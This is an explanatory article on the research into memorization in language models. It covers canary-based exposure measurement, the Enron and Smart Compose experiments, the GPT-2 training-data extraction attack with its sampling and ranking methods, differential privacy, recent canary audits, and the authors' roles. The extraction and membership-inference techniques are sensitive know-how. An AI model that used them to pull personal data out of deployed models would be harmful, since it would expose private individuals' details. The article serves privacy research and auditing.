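# Memorization and Training-Data Extraction in Language Models: The Research of Dawn Song's Group

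## What does it mean for a language model to memorize, and who studied it?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it gives high probability to a large collection of example text, called the training data. Some of that text may be private, such as emails, phone numbers, or a card number someone typed into a message. A model memorizes when it retains particular pieces of the training data as well as the general patterns of the language.

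Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at UC Berkeley, co-wrote two papers on whether a language model can reveal a private detail that occurred only rarely in its training text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018, published 2019) developed a way to measure the risk. They gave the example of an autocomplete system that completes "my social-security number is" with a real number belonging to somebody else. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020, published 2021) recovered hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released to the public. Both teams found that leaks of this general kind can happen.

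### Probabilities and log-perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which may be characters, words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "Mary had a little", the word "lamb" should get a high probability and "the" a low one, common as "the" is, because a noun has to follow. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of these steps:

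$$\Pr(x_1 \dots x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$$

Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so the 2019 team used log-perplexity, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. Measured in bits, it equals the sum of $-\log_2 \Pr(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})$ over the tokens. A low value means that the sequence is likely under the model; researchers often say the model is not very "surprised" by it.

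Take the string 281 and a model that predicts one character at a time. Suppose the model has picked up only that some digit comes next, so that each digit gets a probability of 1/10. Each token then adds about 3.32 bits, the log-perplexity is about 9.97 bits, and the string has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Now suppose that training on a text containing 281 has raised the probabilities to 1/4 for the 2, 1/2 for the 8 after it, and 1/2 for the final 1. The sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 bits, or a probability of 1 in 16. The string has become about 62 times likelier. (The 2021 paper uses plain perplexity, which averages over the tokens and undoes the logarithm. On that scale the same string goes from 10 to about 2.5.)

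A low log-perplexity does not prove memorization. Any decent model of English should give "Mary had a little lamb" a lower log-perplexity than "correct horse battery staple", even if its training data included the second phrase but not the first. Carlini and colleagues therefore planted a random sequence, called a "canary", in the training data and compared its log-perplexity with that of sequences of the same form absent from the data. They based their measure of memorization, exposure, on this comparison.

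### Overtraining, and a mistaken belief about safety

Training lowers the loss, which for a language model is essentially log-perplexity on the training text. It usually works by gradient descent. The training program draws a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the loss on each one (the gradient), averages those directions, and takes a small step. One pass through all the training data is an epoch. Developers often run several epochs, so a single email can change the weights many times.

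The training loss does not distinguish between learning a rule of grammar and memorizing a phone number. Carlini and colleagues pointed out in the GPT-2 paper that a model would achieve the lowest possible loss by memorizing what follows every prefix in the training set.

To check whether a model generalizes, developers hold back some data and measure the model's loss on it, called the validation loss. At first, the training loss and the validation loss fall together. If training goes on too long, the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss starts to rise. In a 2019 example with a large model and a small dataset, the rise began at epoch 16. Overtraining means continuing to train after the validation loss starts to rise. Overfitting, the more common term, usually means that the error on the training data is much lower than the error on new data.

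Earlier research had shown that overfitting is enough to cause privacy leaks, and many attacks exploit it. Many people then assumed that a model that does not overfit does not memorize. Large language models seemed safe by this reasoning because developers often trained them for a single epoch on huge, deduplicated datasets, and their training and test losses were nearly identical. GPT-2's training loss was only about 10% below its test loss. Carlini and colleagues quote a judgement typical of the time, that copying from any given work would be "at most, de minimis", too small to matter.

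The inference fails because the loss is an average. Suppose a model has an average loss of 3 bits per token both on a million training documents of equal length and on new text. If it then memorizes one of those documents so well that its loss drops to 0.1 bits per token, the training average falls by about three millionths of a bit. That change is too small to notice when comparing training and validation loss, yet the document may be fully recoverable. The GPT-2 study found hardly any gap on average, but a few training examples had abnormally low losses. The team left open why those examples did and others did not.

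Carlini and colleagues (2019) tracked their models during training and found that the models began memorizing random inserted text long before they reached their best validation loss. "None of our results are due to overtraining," they wrote. Stopping training at the best validation loss therefore does not prevent memorization.

GPT-2 is an imperfect test of the strongest form of the belief, because it trained for about 12 epochs and OpenAI had removed only duplicate documents, so a string could still recur many times within one page. The result refutes the claim that a model without a train-test gap has memorized nothing, but it is weaker evidence about a model that trains for a single epoch on text with no repeats.

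### Which memorization is a problem

Training is meant to make a model retain some information. A model has to store the spelling of words, for example. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the text "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA", it continued with 94107, a correct postal code for the city, and few people would object to that.

The 2019 paper uses the term "unintended memorization" only for the memorization of training data that is irrelevant to the task and does not improve accuracy. One person's card number is the clearest example, since knowing it does not help predict anyone else's sentences. The 2021 paper uses the term "k-eidetic memorization" for the memorization of a string that an outsider can extract and that appears in at most k training documents. Memorization is more worrying when k is smaller.

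The number of times a piece of information appears in the training data does not always show whether it is general knowledge or a secret. The postal code of a small town may appear on only a handful of pages and still be useful knowledge, while the name of an unreleased product may appear hundreds of times in a company's internal email and still be secret. The advantage of counting is that a researcher can do it, with help from someone who has access to the training data.

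### What an attacker can learn, and with what access

Privacy attacks on trained models vary widely in how much they reveal. In membership inference, the attacker already has a piece of text and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm if the training data is a clinic's patient notes, for example.

In a model inversion attack on a face-recognition system, the attacker searches for the image that the system most confidently identifies as a certain person. The result often resembles that person, but it is a blurry average, not a photograph from the training set.

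Training-data extraction recovers the training text verbatim. Exact recovery matters for secrets such as card numbers, which are useless with one wrong digit, whereas an approximate face is still recognizable. Before the GPT-2 study, researchers had managed extraction only on small models in artificial training setups, or when the attacker already knew what kind of secret to look for. The GPT-2 team combined extraction with another attack, generating large amounts of text and then using membership inference to pick out the samples that looked memorized.

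Both papers assume an attacker who can send the model any text, as often as they like, and read the probabilities it returns, but who cannot inspect its weights or internal activations. Security researchers call this black-box access. The attacker also does not tamper with training, unlike in some earlier work on models that leak data. The 2019 attacker wants a particular secret and knows its format, while the 2021 attacker accepts any training text the model outputs.

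In 2021, Carlini and colleagues called this kind of attack highly realistic because OpenAI already offered its larger model GPT-3 through a black-box interface. The 2019 team had been more guarded about its own extraction algorithm, noting that deployed models usually return only the most likely output, without probabilities, and that a real attacker may not know the text surrounding a secret. The lack of probabilities affects the GPT-2 attack too, since most of its methods for ranking samples need them. Training data can also leak without an attacker. The 2021 team found at least one memorized training example among 1,000 samples of GPT-3 output that OpenAI itself had posted.

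### Differential privacy

The main formal defense in both papers is differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much any one training record can change what an algorithm outputs. Here the algorithm is the training procedure and its output is the finished model. A randomized algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

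for every set $S$ of possible outputs and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in at most one record.

Let $S$ be the set of models that complete "Alice's card number is" correctly, and suppose that training without Alice's one message produces a model in $S$ with probability one in a million. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding her message can raise that probability to at most 2.72 in a million, plus $\delta$, a small allowance for cases in which the main bound fails. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the factor is about 22,000, so the maximum is roughly 2%, plus $\delta$. Carlini and colleagues give $\varepsilon = 1$ and a $\delta$ smaller than one divided by the number of training records as the typical choice for a strong guarantee.

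The usual way to train a neural network under this constraint is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It changes ordinary gradient descent in two places:

1. It computes the gradient of each example separately and clips it. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the algorithm scales it down to that limit. With a limit of 10, the value in the 2019 experiments, a gradient of length 40 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 3 stays as it is.
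2. It adds random Gaussian noise, scaled to the clipping limit, before it updates the weights.

An unusual secret string tends to produce a large gradient because the model predicts it badly. Clipping limits that gradient's size, and the added noise masks what remains. The model still learns ordinary grammar because thousands of examples push the weights in the same direction. More noise relative to the clipping limit gives a smaller $\varepsilon$.

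The method slows training and usually lowers accuracy, especially on rare material. The loss of accuracy is hard to avoid because the method works by reducing the influence of whatever is rare. It is also hard to define what counts as one record. Carlini and colleagues note that a person's name and phone number may appear on several webpages, so protecting each webpage does not guarantee protection for each person, and text scraped from the open web has no labels showing whose it is.

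### Who did the work

*The Secret Sharer* has five authors. The first author, Nicholas Carlini, listed affiliations with both Google Brain and Berkeley. Chang Liu and Song were at Berkeley, Úlfar Erlingsson was at Google Brain, and Jernej Kos was at the National University of Singapore. The GPT-2 paper has twelve authors, from Google, Stanford, Berkeley, Northeastern, OpenAI, Harvard and Apple. Only Carlini, Erlingsson and Song worked on both papers.

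The second paper's contribution statement credits Song and five others with proposing the research question and framing the threat model. She also advised on the security goals with Erlingsson and Alina Oprea, and helped write and edit the paper. The statement credits other people with the definitions of memorization, the attack code and the manual review of samples. Eric Wallace, the only other Berkeley author, helped review the samples. USENIX, whose security conference published *The Secret Sharer*, describes him as a PhD student advised by Song and Dan Klein.

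Neither paper lists the Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI), where Song is now based, as an author affiliation or funder. The center's exact founding date is uncertain, but it existed by 2 February 2022, when the Algorand Foundation (2022), a blockchain organization, announced its support for the center.

According to Berkeley RDI's own slides, *The 3rd Annual Summit on Decentralization and AI* (2025), Song was co-director of the center as of that summer, with Christine Parlour, whose field is finance. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* also calls Song co-director, but MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, calls her director.

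Outside Berkeley, Song has since joined Meta and apparently been let go. Meta made her a vice president of AI research in June 2026, according to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026). On 2 October, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta was letting go the employees it had hired from Virtue AI, a startup Song co-founded. A day later, the South Korean reporter 전 (2026) named Song among those hires in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* and still described her as co-director of RDI.

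"Song's group" is a fair label for the 2019 paper only if Google Brain is also credited. It is a loose label for the 2021 GPT-2 paper, because only two of the twelve authors were from Berkeley. Carlini is the first author of both papers and has a better claim than Song to be the link between them. Song's documented contribution to the 2021 paper was in choosing the problem and deciding what a security result should look like.

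## How can one measure whether a model has memorized a secret?

The 2019 test by Carlini and colleagues plants a randomly chosen sequence, called a canary, in the training data and compares its log-perplexity with that of the other sequences that could have been chosen. If the canary's log-perplexity is much lower than the others', the reason is probably that the model trained on it. The comparison is necessary because log-perplexity also depends on the model, the dataset and how ordinary the wording is, so it cannot show memorization on its own.

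### From canary to exposure

The tester picks a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, fills the blanks at random, and adds the resulting canary to the training data one or more times. The tester then trains the model with the same optimizer, number of steps and other settings as the real product, since each can affect memorization. Afterwards the tester sorts every possible way to fill the blanks by its log-perplexity under the trained model, and the canary's rank is its position in that list.

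In one run, Carlini and colleagues inserted the canary 281265017 into the Penn Treebank, about 5 MB of financial news. They then scored all one billion nine-digit numbers. The canary ranked first, at 14.63 bits. The second-ranked number, 281265117, differs in one digit and scored 18.56 bits, so the model gave the canary about 15 times the probability of that number.

Rank becomes a measure of memorization by way of guessing. Let $|R|$ be the number of possible canaries. An attacker without the model tries them in random order and needs about $|R|/2$ guesses on average. An attacker with the model tries the likeliest first and needs exactly as many guesses as the canary's rank. The model therefore cuts the work by a factor of

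$$\frac{|R|/2}{\text{rank}}$$

The base-2 logarithm of this factor is $\log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank} - 1$. Dropping the constant gives the definition of exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

For nine digits, $\log_2 |R|$ is about 29.9. A canary at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9 bits, and one at rank 1,000 has 19.9. A canary in the middle of the list, at rank 500 million, has an exposure of 1, which means the model does not reduce the expected number of guesses needed to find it.

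Even an unmemorized canary can get a small positive exposure by chance. If the model has memorized nothing, every rank is equally likely, so the probability that a canary has an exposure of at least $k$ bits is $2^{-k}$. One unmemorized canary in eight will reach 3 bits, but only about one in a thousand will reach 10.

A secret can have high exposure even if the model does not output it when prompted. Carlini's (2019) plain-language account of the work, *Evaluating and testing unintended memorization in neural networks*, reported that the model did not produce 281265017 when prompted with "the random number is", although that number was the most likely of the billion possibilities. When prompted with "the random number is 2812", the model produced the other five digits.

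### Estimating exposure without the full list

A tester can feasibly score a billion candidates with a small model, but not every possible card number. The tester can instead estimate exposure from a random sample, because exposure is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a random candidate has a log-perplexity at or below the canary's. If one random candidate in eight has a log-perplexity that low, the exposure is about 3.

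Sampling cannot precisely measure exposure for the most strongly memorized canaries. If none of a million samples has a lower log-perplexity than the canary, the tester learns only that the canary's exposure is probably above 18 or so. Carlini and colleagues therefore fitted a skew-normal curve (a bell curve that can lean to one side) to the sampled log-perplexities and estimated exposure from the area under the curve to the left of the canary's log-perplexity. In the nine-digit experiment, the curve fit closely, and a standard goodness-of-fit test on a million samples did not reject it.

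This estimate has no upper limit, which is why the paper reports exposures of 35 to 38 for nine-digit canaries whose true maximum is 29.9. The excess helps distinguish a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead. But these high estimates are extrapolations into the extreme tail of the distribution, and a good fit over a million samples is weak evidence about that tail, so differences of a few bits between them deserve little weight.

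### Does high exposure mean that a secret can be extracted?

To find out, the team needed a way to extract secrets from a model without trying every candidate. They estimated that trying every 16-digit card number could take 4,100 years on one graphics processor.

Their search arranges partial strings in a tree. The root is the empty string, each branch adds one token, and a branch's length is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model assigns to that token. The lengths along a path add up to the log-perplexity of the finished string, so the most likely secret is at the end of the shortest path from the root to a leaf. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, finds this path by always extending the shortest partial path found so far.

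Suppose the secret is the two-digit number 28, and the model gives a first digit of 7 a probability of 0.4 (1.32 bits) and a first digit of 2 a probability of 0.3 (1.74 bits). After a 7, all ten digits are equally likely, but after a 2, an 8 has a probability of 0.9. A program that always picks the most likely next digit starts with 7 and misses the secret. The shortest-path search also extends 7 first, but every number starting with 7 totals 4.64 bits. It then extends 2, finds 28 at 1.89 bits, and stops without checking any numbers that begin with the other eight digits.

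In practice, Carlini and colleagues extended many partial strings at once, because a graphics processor can score thousands in the time it takes to score one. This made the search 50 to 500 times faster, but the first complete string it found might not be the best, so they continued the search for as many steps again and kept the best result. The search needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion to find a fully memorized nine-digit canary.

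They then trained many models that had memorized a random two-word phrase to different degrees. There were about $2^{30}$ possible phrases, so extraction should become possible at an exposure of around 30. Extraction always succeeded when exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. Exposure therefore predicts extraction well, at least when the attacker uses this search and knows the format.

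### How much did the models memorize?

Many of the experiments used a small LSTM with about 600,000 parameters. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. The team added one sentence to the Penn Treebank, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", and trained the model until its validation loss was lowest. Given the first two to four digits of the number, the model completed the rest.

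Translation models were vulnerable too. After a single insertion, the canary was 1,000 times more likely than chance, and after four the model had fully memorized it. In a larger word-level model trained on Wikipedia text, memorization depended heavily on the settings. Carlini and colleagues inserted a canary five times and trained many versions of the model. The most accurate version memorized the canary well enough for it to be extracted, while others of similar accuracy memorized less. Developers can therefore use exposure to choose among similarly accurate models.

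Batch size (the number of examples used for each update) was one of the settings that affected exposure. In a small model with 200 units per layer, exposure rose from 9 with batches of 16 to 32.5 with batches of 128, although the loss hardly changed.

Memorization also began early. With a canary placed near the start of the data, exposure jumped each time the model trained on it and fell gradually in between, reaching 3 after one epoch and 8 after three. A separate run used only 5% of the Penn Treebank so that the model would soon overtrain. Loss on unseen text was lowest at epoch 10, when exposure also peaked. Exposure was lower by epoch 40, but this made no practical difference because the canary stayed at rank 1. The timing again suggests that overtraining did not cause the memorization.

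#### Real secrets in the Enron emails

Canaries are artificial, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets already in the data. They used several hundred thousand emails from the energy company Enron, which US regulators had released during an investigation. Some contained social security and card numbers. The team trained a separate small model on the emails of each user who had sent such a secret. The search recovered three of the ten secrets, each in under an hour.

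| Type of secret | Exposures of those extracted | Exposures of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Social security number | 32 | 22, 16, 13, 13, 10 |
| Card number | 52, 48 | 36, 29 |

An exposure of 32 was enough for a social security number, but 36 was not enough for a card number, because there are far more possible card numbers. A nine-digit social security number has $10^9$ possible values, or 29.9 bits, so an estimated exposure of 32 puts it at the top of the list of candidates. A sixteen-digit card number has $10^{16}$ possible values, or about 53 bits, so an exposure of 36 still leaves roughly 145,000 candidates ahead of it.

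By the same reasoning, about 35 other candidates should have ranked above a card number with an exposure of 48, and the paper does not explain why the search still found it. The true list of candidates may be shorter than all 16-digit combinations, because the last digit of a real card number is a checksum and the first few identify the issuer. The exposure estimate may also have been a few bits too low.

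#### Smart Compose

The largest test was on Smart Compose, a model that Google trained on the emails of millions of users to suggest how to finish a sentence. The canaries were strings of five or seven random words, which Carlini and colleagues inserted between 1 and 10,000 times among more than a billion training sequences. The tester knew the first two and last two words of a canary and ranked the possibilities for the middle.

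At one occurrence in a billion, exposure was negligible. Even 10,000 insertions raised it only to about 10, which makes the phrase 1,000 times more likely than chance. With three blanks and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, the maximum exposure was 40 bits or more, so the canary was far from extractable. This was partly because the model trained for a single epoch, whereas the small models trained repeatedly on a few megabytes of text. The authors recommended using such results to limit how much a model can learn from any small group of users.

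### Which defences worked?

Many developers blamed memorization on overfitting, so the team first tried the standard remedies for overfitting. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, reduced overfitting but left exposure unchanged. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't significantly change exposure either.

The small model's weights took up 2.4 MB, and the Penn Treebank compresses to 1.7 MB, so in principle the model had room for a full copy. Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, cut the weights from 32 bits to 8 and shrank the model to about 0.6 MB. That was too small for a full copy, yet the canary stayed at rank 1 and the loss rose only from 1.18 to 1.19.

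To filter secrets out of the training data, Carlini and colleagues trained two models on separate portions of the text and removed every sentence on which the models' perplexities disagreed, expecting only the model trained on a secret to assign it a high probability. This caught many secrets but missed some, and it is unreliable when the same secret occurs in both portions.

DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise during training, was the only defence that removed the signal. The table gives results for the small model with one inserted canary. All but one run used RMSProp, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight.

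| Training method | ε | Loss on unseen text | Estimated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp, no privacy | none | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Plain gradient descent, no privacy | none | 1.86 | 9.5 |
| DP-SGD | 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |
| DP-SGD | 1.21 | 1.59 | 2.3 |
| DP-SGD | 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| DP-SGD | 89 | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| DP-SGD | 200 million | 1.32 | 3.2 |
| DP-SGD | 1 billion | 1.26 | 2.8 |

An ε of a billion guarantees nothing in practice, yet exposure still fell to a level that an unmemorized canary reaches by chance about one time in seven. The model trained with plain gradient descent had a higher loss than any private model in the table, but its exposure was still 9.5, which suggests that weaker learning alone does not explain why the private models memorized less.

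Even the most accurate private model had a loss nearly 8% higher than the ordinary model's, and at an ε of 0.65 the loss was 44% higher. Private training also took 10 to 100 times as long, with code that the team had not optimized.

Carlini describes differential privacy as an upper bound on leakage and exposure as a lower bound, with the true leakage somewhere between. At an ε of a billion, the two bounds are so far apart that they barely narrow down the true leakage. The experiment supports using weak noise rather than none, but another kind of secret might still have leaked, or a better attack might have succeeded.

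### Canary audits today

A low exposure score measures only how strongly one model memorized one kind of canary. Most of the 2019 models were small recurrent networks, while today's large language models are mostly transformers, a different design, with billions of parameters. Auditors still use canaries on these models, but recent work has found that the choice of canary can change the result.

Developers of large models, including PaLM 2 and Gemini, have inserted thousands of canaries made of random tokens into their training data and concluded that their models memorize little, while outside researchers kept extracting training data from production models. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute the discrepancy to the canaries, because extraction finds whatever a model memorized best, and a random string may not be easy to memorize. They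 tried canaries built from rare tokens, unlikely pairs of tokens, and new tokens that occur nowhere else in training.

Their test was membership inference, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the canaries left out of training. In a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, it detected 4.2% of the random canaries and 49.6% of those with new tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B, it detected more of the random canaries, 44.2% against 28.2%. But random canaries were harder to detect on the other nine models, so the Smart Compose figures, which came from random words, may well understate the worst case for that system.

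Panda and colleagues also audited differentially private training. Using their canaries on a model trained with a guarantee of ε = 4, they showed that the true ε was at least about 1, while random canaries gave a lower bound near zero. A lower bound above the promised ε would have revealed a bug in the training code. However, the audit needed repetition, and it found nothing when the model trained on each canary only about once.

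At Google, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, returned to the Enron emails, fine-tuning the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They had a language model write strange but mostly readable emails to serve as canaries. The strangest were easiest to detect by membership inference, but moderately odd ones were easiest to reconstruct word for word, so the best canary depends on which attack the auditor is testing. They also had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 new emails and trained a second model on those alone. They could still detect traces of the original canaries in the second model, so synthetic text released in place of private data can still leak information about that data.

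All these methods require someone to plant the canaries before training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to audit models that have already been trained. Code repositories and web forums contain many random strings with a fixed format, such as cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate new strings in the same format and rank the real one among them, as in the 2019 comparison, with the real string serving as the canary.

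The most direct test of canaries themselves is OpenAI's *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026). It studied fine-tuning, in which a model learns to produce a given response to a given input. Each canary's response contained a random code. With four-digit codes there are 10,000 candidates, so exposure is at most 13.3.

Exposure depended most on whether the code also appeared in the input. When it did, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had a median exposure below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions. When the researchers blanked the code out of the input, the median reached the maximum by 16 repetitions. The model could learn to copy a code that appeared in the input, and when the researchers swapped in a different code, it copied that one instead. If the code was blanked out, the model had to memorize it to get the response right. An audit using one kind of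 data can therefore give badly wrong results for the other kind.

Exposure also depended on when the secret appeared during training. On the same model, when the size of the training steps stayed constant, eight late appearances gave a median exposure of 13.3, compared with 3.7 for eight early ones. When the steps shrank over time, as they do in many real training runs, early appearances gave the higher exposure, at 8.8 compared with 1.3 for late ones.

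Canaries also affected one another. Those that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, and 13.3 when others in the same run appeared more often. The two kinds of run also differed in their total number of canary appearances, so mixing frequencies may not be the whole cause. The procedure suggested in 2019 was to insert some canaries once and others hundreds or thousands of times into the same training data. In fine-tuning, at least, this can make rare secrets look more exposed than they would alone.

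Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend that auditors test with the secret visible, hidden, and replaced, vary the timing and the other canaries, and report exposure separately from recovery. A code can rank first among all 10,000 and still not appear when the model picks the most likely token at each step. The number 281265017 also did not appear this way in 2019.

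## Can an outsider recover training text from a large language model?

Only someone who controls the training data can run a canary test, and the 2019 search for secrets in the Enron emails relied on knowing the secrets' format. The GPT-2 team had neither advantage. OpenAI had not released the training text, about 40 GB from webpages that Reddit users had linked to, and nobody knew in advance what the model had memorized. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?*, a 2021 blog post by Wallace, Tramèr and two of their coauthors on the GPT-2 paper, pointed out that it might have memorized card numbers, book passages or code.

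### What counts as extractable

Carlini and colleagues call a string $s$ extractable if some prompt $c$ makes it the model's most likely continuation of that length:

$$s = \underset{s' :\, |s'| = N}{\arg\max}\; f_\theta(s' \mid c)$$

Here $N$ is the length of $s$, and $f_\theta(s' \mid c)$ is the probability the model gives to the continuation $s'$ after the prompt $c$. Nobody can check every long continuation, so the team generated text from the model with standard methods and examined the output.

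For k-eidetic memorization, the number of documents in the training set $X$ that contain the string must also be at most $k$:

$$|\{x \in X : s \subseteq x\}| \le k$$

For GPT-2, a document is a whole webpage, so an extractable phone number that appears on three pages is 3-eidetic memorized. A string that appears 300 times on a single page still has $k = 1$.

### Generating text and picking out the memorized parts

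In a first attempt, the team drew 200,000 samples of 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) from the largest GPT-2, starting from an empty prompt, and sorted them by perplexity. The samples with the lowest perplexity included the MIT software license and the user guidelines of the streaming site Vaughn Live, which came up several hundred times. All the memorized text had probably occurred many times in the training data. Much of the other low-perplexity text was a repeated phrase, such as "I love you", to which GPT-2 assigns high probability whether or not the text was in its training data.

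To get more varied samples, the team added two ways of generating text. The first began with a high temperature setting, which flattens the probabilities so that the model picks unlikely tokens more often. The temperature fell from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens, so a sample could start somewhere unusual and then follow a memorized passage without randomly straying from it. The second started each sample with 5 to 10 tokens of web text that the team had collected separately.

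Low perplexity alone does not prove memorization, so the ranking also used a second measure: the bits per token that the smallest GPT-2 needs for a text, divided by the bits per token that the largest needs. The smallest model has less than a tenth of the parameters and probably memorized less. Suppose the largest model needs 0.4 bits per token both for a page of "I love you" and for a memorized string of random characters. If the smallest needs 0.5 bits for the repetition and 5 bits for the random string, the ratio is 1.25 for the first text and 12.5 for the second. The high ratio marks the random string as probably memorized.

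The file compressor zlib can serve the same purpose. It shrinks repetitive text to almost nothing but barely shrinks random characters, so a text that GPT-2 predicts easily and zlib cannot shrink may have been memorized. However, zlib does not account for how common a text is on the web, which is probably why it mostly picked out widespread material such as licenses and news headlines. It found only one random-looking sequence, compared with 13 for the smallest GPT-2 and 10 for the medium one.

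Two more rankings used only the largest model. One compared a sample's perplexity before and after converting it to lower case, since the model's low perplexity on memorized text often depends on the exact capitalization. The other used the lowest perplexity of any 50-token stretch, to catch memorized text inside ordinary prose.

The team combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it, for 18 configurations, and generated 600,000 samples in all. For each configuration, they chose 100 samples from the top 1,000, favoring the highest ranks. One of four authors searched the web for an exact match to some non-trivial part of each sample. OpenAI then checked all 1,800 samples against the training data, using a looser test that looked for the same three-token sequences close together. This confirmed 604 distinct memorized examples, or 33.5% of the 1,800. The table shows how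 many of the 100 samples in each configuration were memorized.

| Ranking method | Empty prompt | High starting temperature | Web-text prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Against the smallest GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Against the medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Against zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Against lower-case text | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Best 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |

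Prompting with web text worked best for every ranking method. With zlib, it gave the top result of 67%.

### What the model gave back

Most of the recovered text was harmless. It included 109 pieces of news, 79 software logs or error reports, 54 licenses or terms of use, and 25 religious texts. But 46 examples named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. Google's *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (2020) describes a case where a prompt beginning "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg" returned a person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address. Wallace and colleagues found this person's details on only six webpages.

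All of this had been public at some point. The team was partly concerned about context, because someone who posts a phone number for questions about a software project has not agreed to let a chatbot give it to strangers. GPT-2 also combined unrelated facts. One sample attributed a real 2013 murder to a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. Other samples contained text that its owners had since removed from the web.

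Some passages were much longer than 256 tokens. Given the first two lines of a configuration file for the game *Dirty Bomb*, GPT-2 produced the remaining 1,446 lines with more than 99% of the characters correct.

The team chose GPT-2 partly for ethical reasons, since the model and the webpages it was trained on were already public. They masked personal details in the paper, obtained permission from the person in their main example, and reported their findings to OpenAI. They acknowledged that masking offers limited protection, because anyone can repeat the attack, and they published their code.

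### Why 604 is a minimum

The 33.5% measures how well the rankings pick out memorized text, not how often GPT-2 produces it. Carlini and colleagues inspected only 1,800 of the 600,000 samples. Even if none of the others contained memorized text, the share would be 604 in 600,000, or 0.1%. They call this "likely an extremely loose lower bound". The 0.1% is also not a rate for ordinary use, since a third of the samples started at a temperature that few products would choose.

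The recovered text is a tiny share of the training data, about 0.00001% according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. If they meant share by size, this looks too low, because 0.00001% of 40 GB is 4 kilobytes, or about seven characters for each of the 604 samples. If all the samples were training text from beginning to end, they would total roughly 600 kilobytes, or 0.0015%. Nasr and colleagues also concluded that such attacks recover much more training data than researchers had been able to verify.

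Better prompts would also have found more memorized text. When the team gave GPT-2 "3.14159" and took the most likely token at each step, the model produced 25 correct digits of π. With "pi is 3.14159" it produced 799. GPT-2 didn't reliably reproduce any of the 273 examples found with web-text prompts when given the same short prompt, but it reliably reproduced nearly all of them when given all the text before the memorized passage.

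### Model size, repetition and the "one document" claim

Carlini and colleagues studied repetition using a page in the training data that listed Reddit links, some of them many times. They prompted three sizes of GPT-2 with the opening characters that the links shared and drew 10,000 continuations from each model. A link counted only if the model reproduced it exactly, including a six-character random code. The models were trained on the same data with the same algorithm, so size was the main difference.

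The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every link that occurred at least 33 times. According to the paper, the medium model produced half of the links, although the published selection shows four out of ten. The smallest model produced none. When the team also supplied the six-character code and searched more thoroughly, the medium model recovered four more and the smallest recovered one, which occurred 359 times. No model produced any listed link that occurred 17 times or fewer.

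The abstract of "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" states that each of the extracted sequences it lists, which include contact details, chat logs, code and random identifiers, appeared "in just one document in the training data". This conflicts with the paper's own description of the contact details in its main example, which it places in "just a few documents". The claim is correct for the random strings, but readers could easily mistake it to mean that each string appeared only once. The paper lists nine such strings, and each occurs between 10 and 311 times within its document.

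The least repeated of the nine strings, which is 87 characters long, appeared about 120 times over GPT-2's roughly 12 epochs of training. "Eidetic" memory means recall after a single look, which these results don't show. Carlini and colleagues state that their definition counts documents, not occurrences, but the term is still easy to misread.

The finding still matters because repetition within one page is common on the web. The training data included leaked emails in which each reply quoted the messages before it, so a link that someone had sent once could appear dozens of times. But 33 is not a general threshold, because the model reproduced the 87-character string after 10 occurrences and failed to reproduce links with 17. The nine strings are also just those that a broad search happened to find, so they don't show how many equally repeated strings it missed.

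### When is a match evidence of memorization?

Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that their definition of extractability has a flaw. Many models will repeat any sentence included in a prompt that begins "Repeat the following sentence", so every string counts as extractable. Banning that prompt does not help much, because an attacker could ask the model to put a sentence into lower case instead. The team avoided the problem by using only short prompts.

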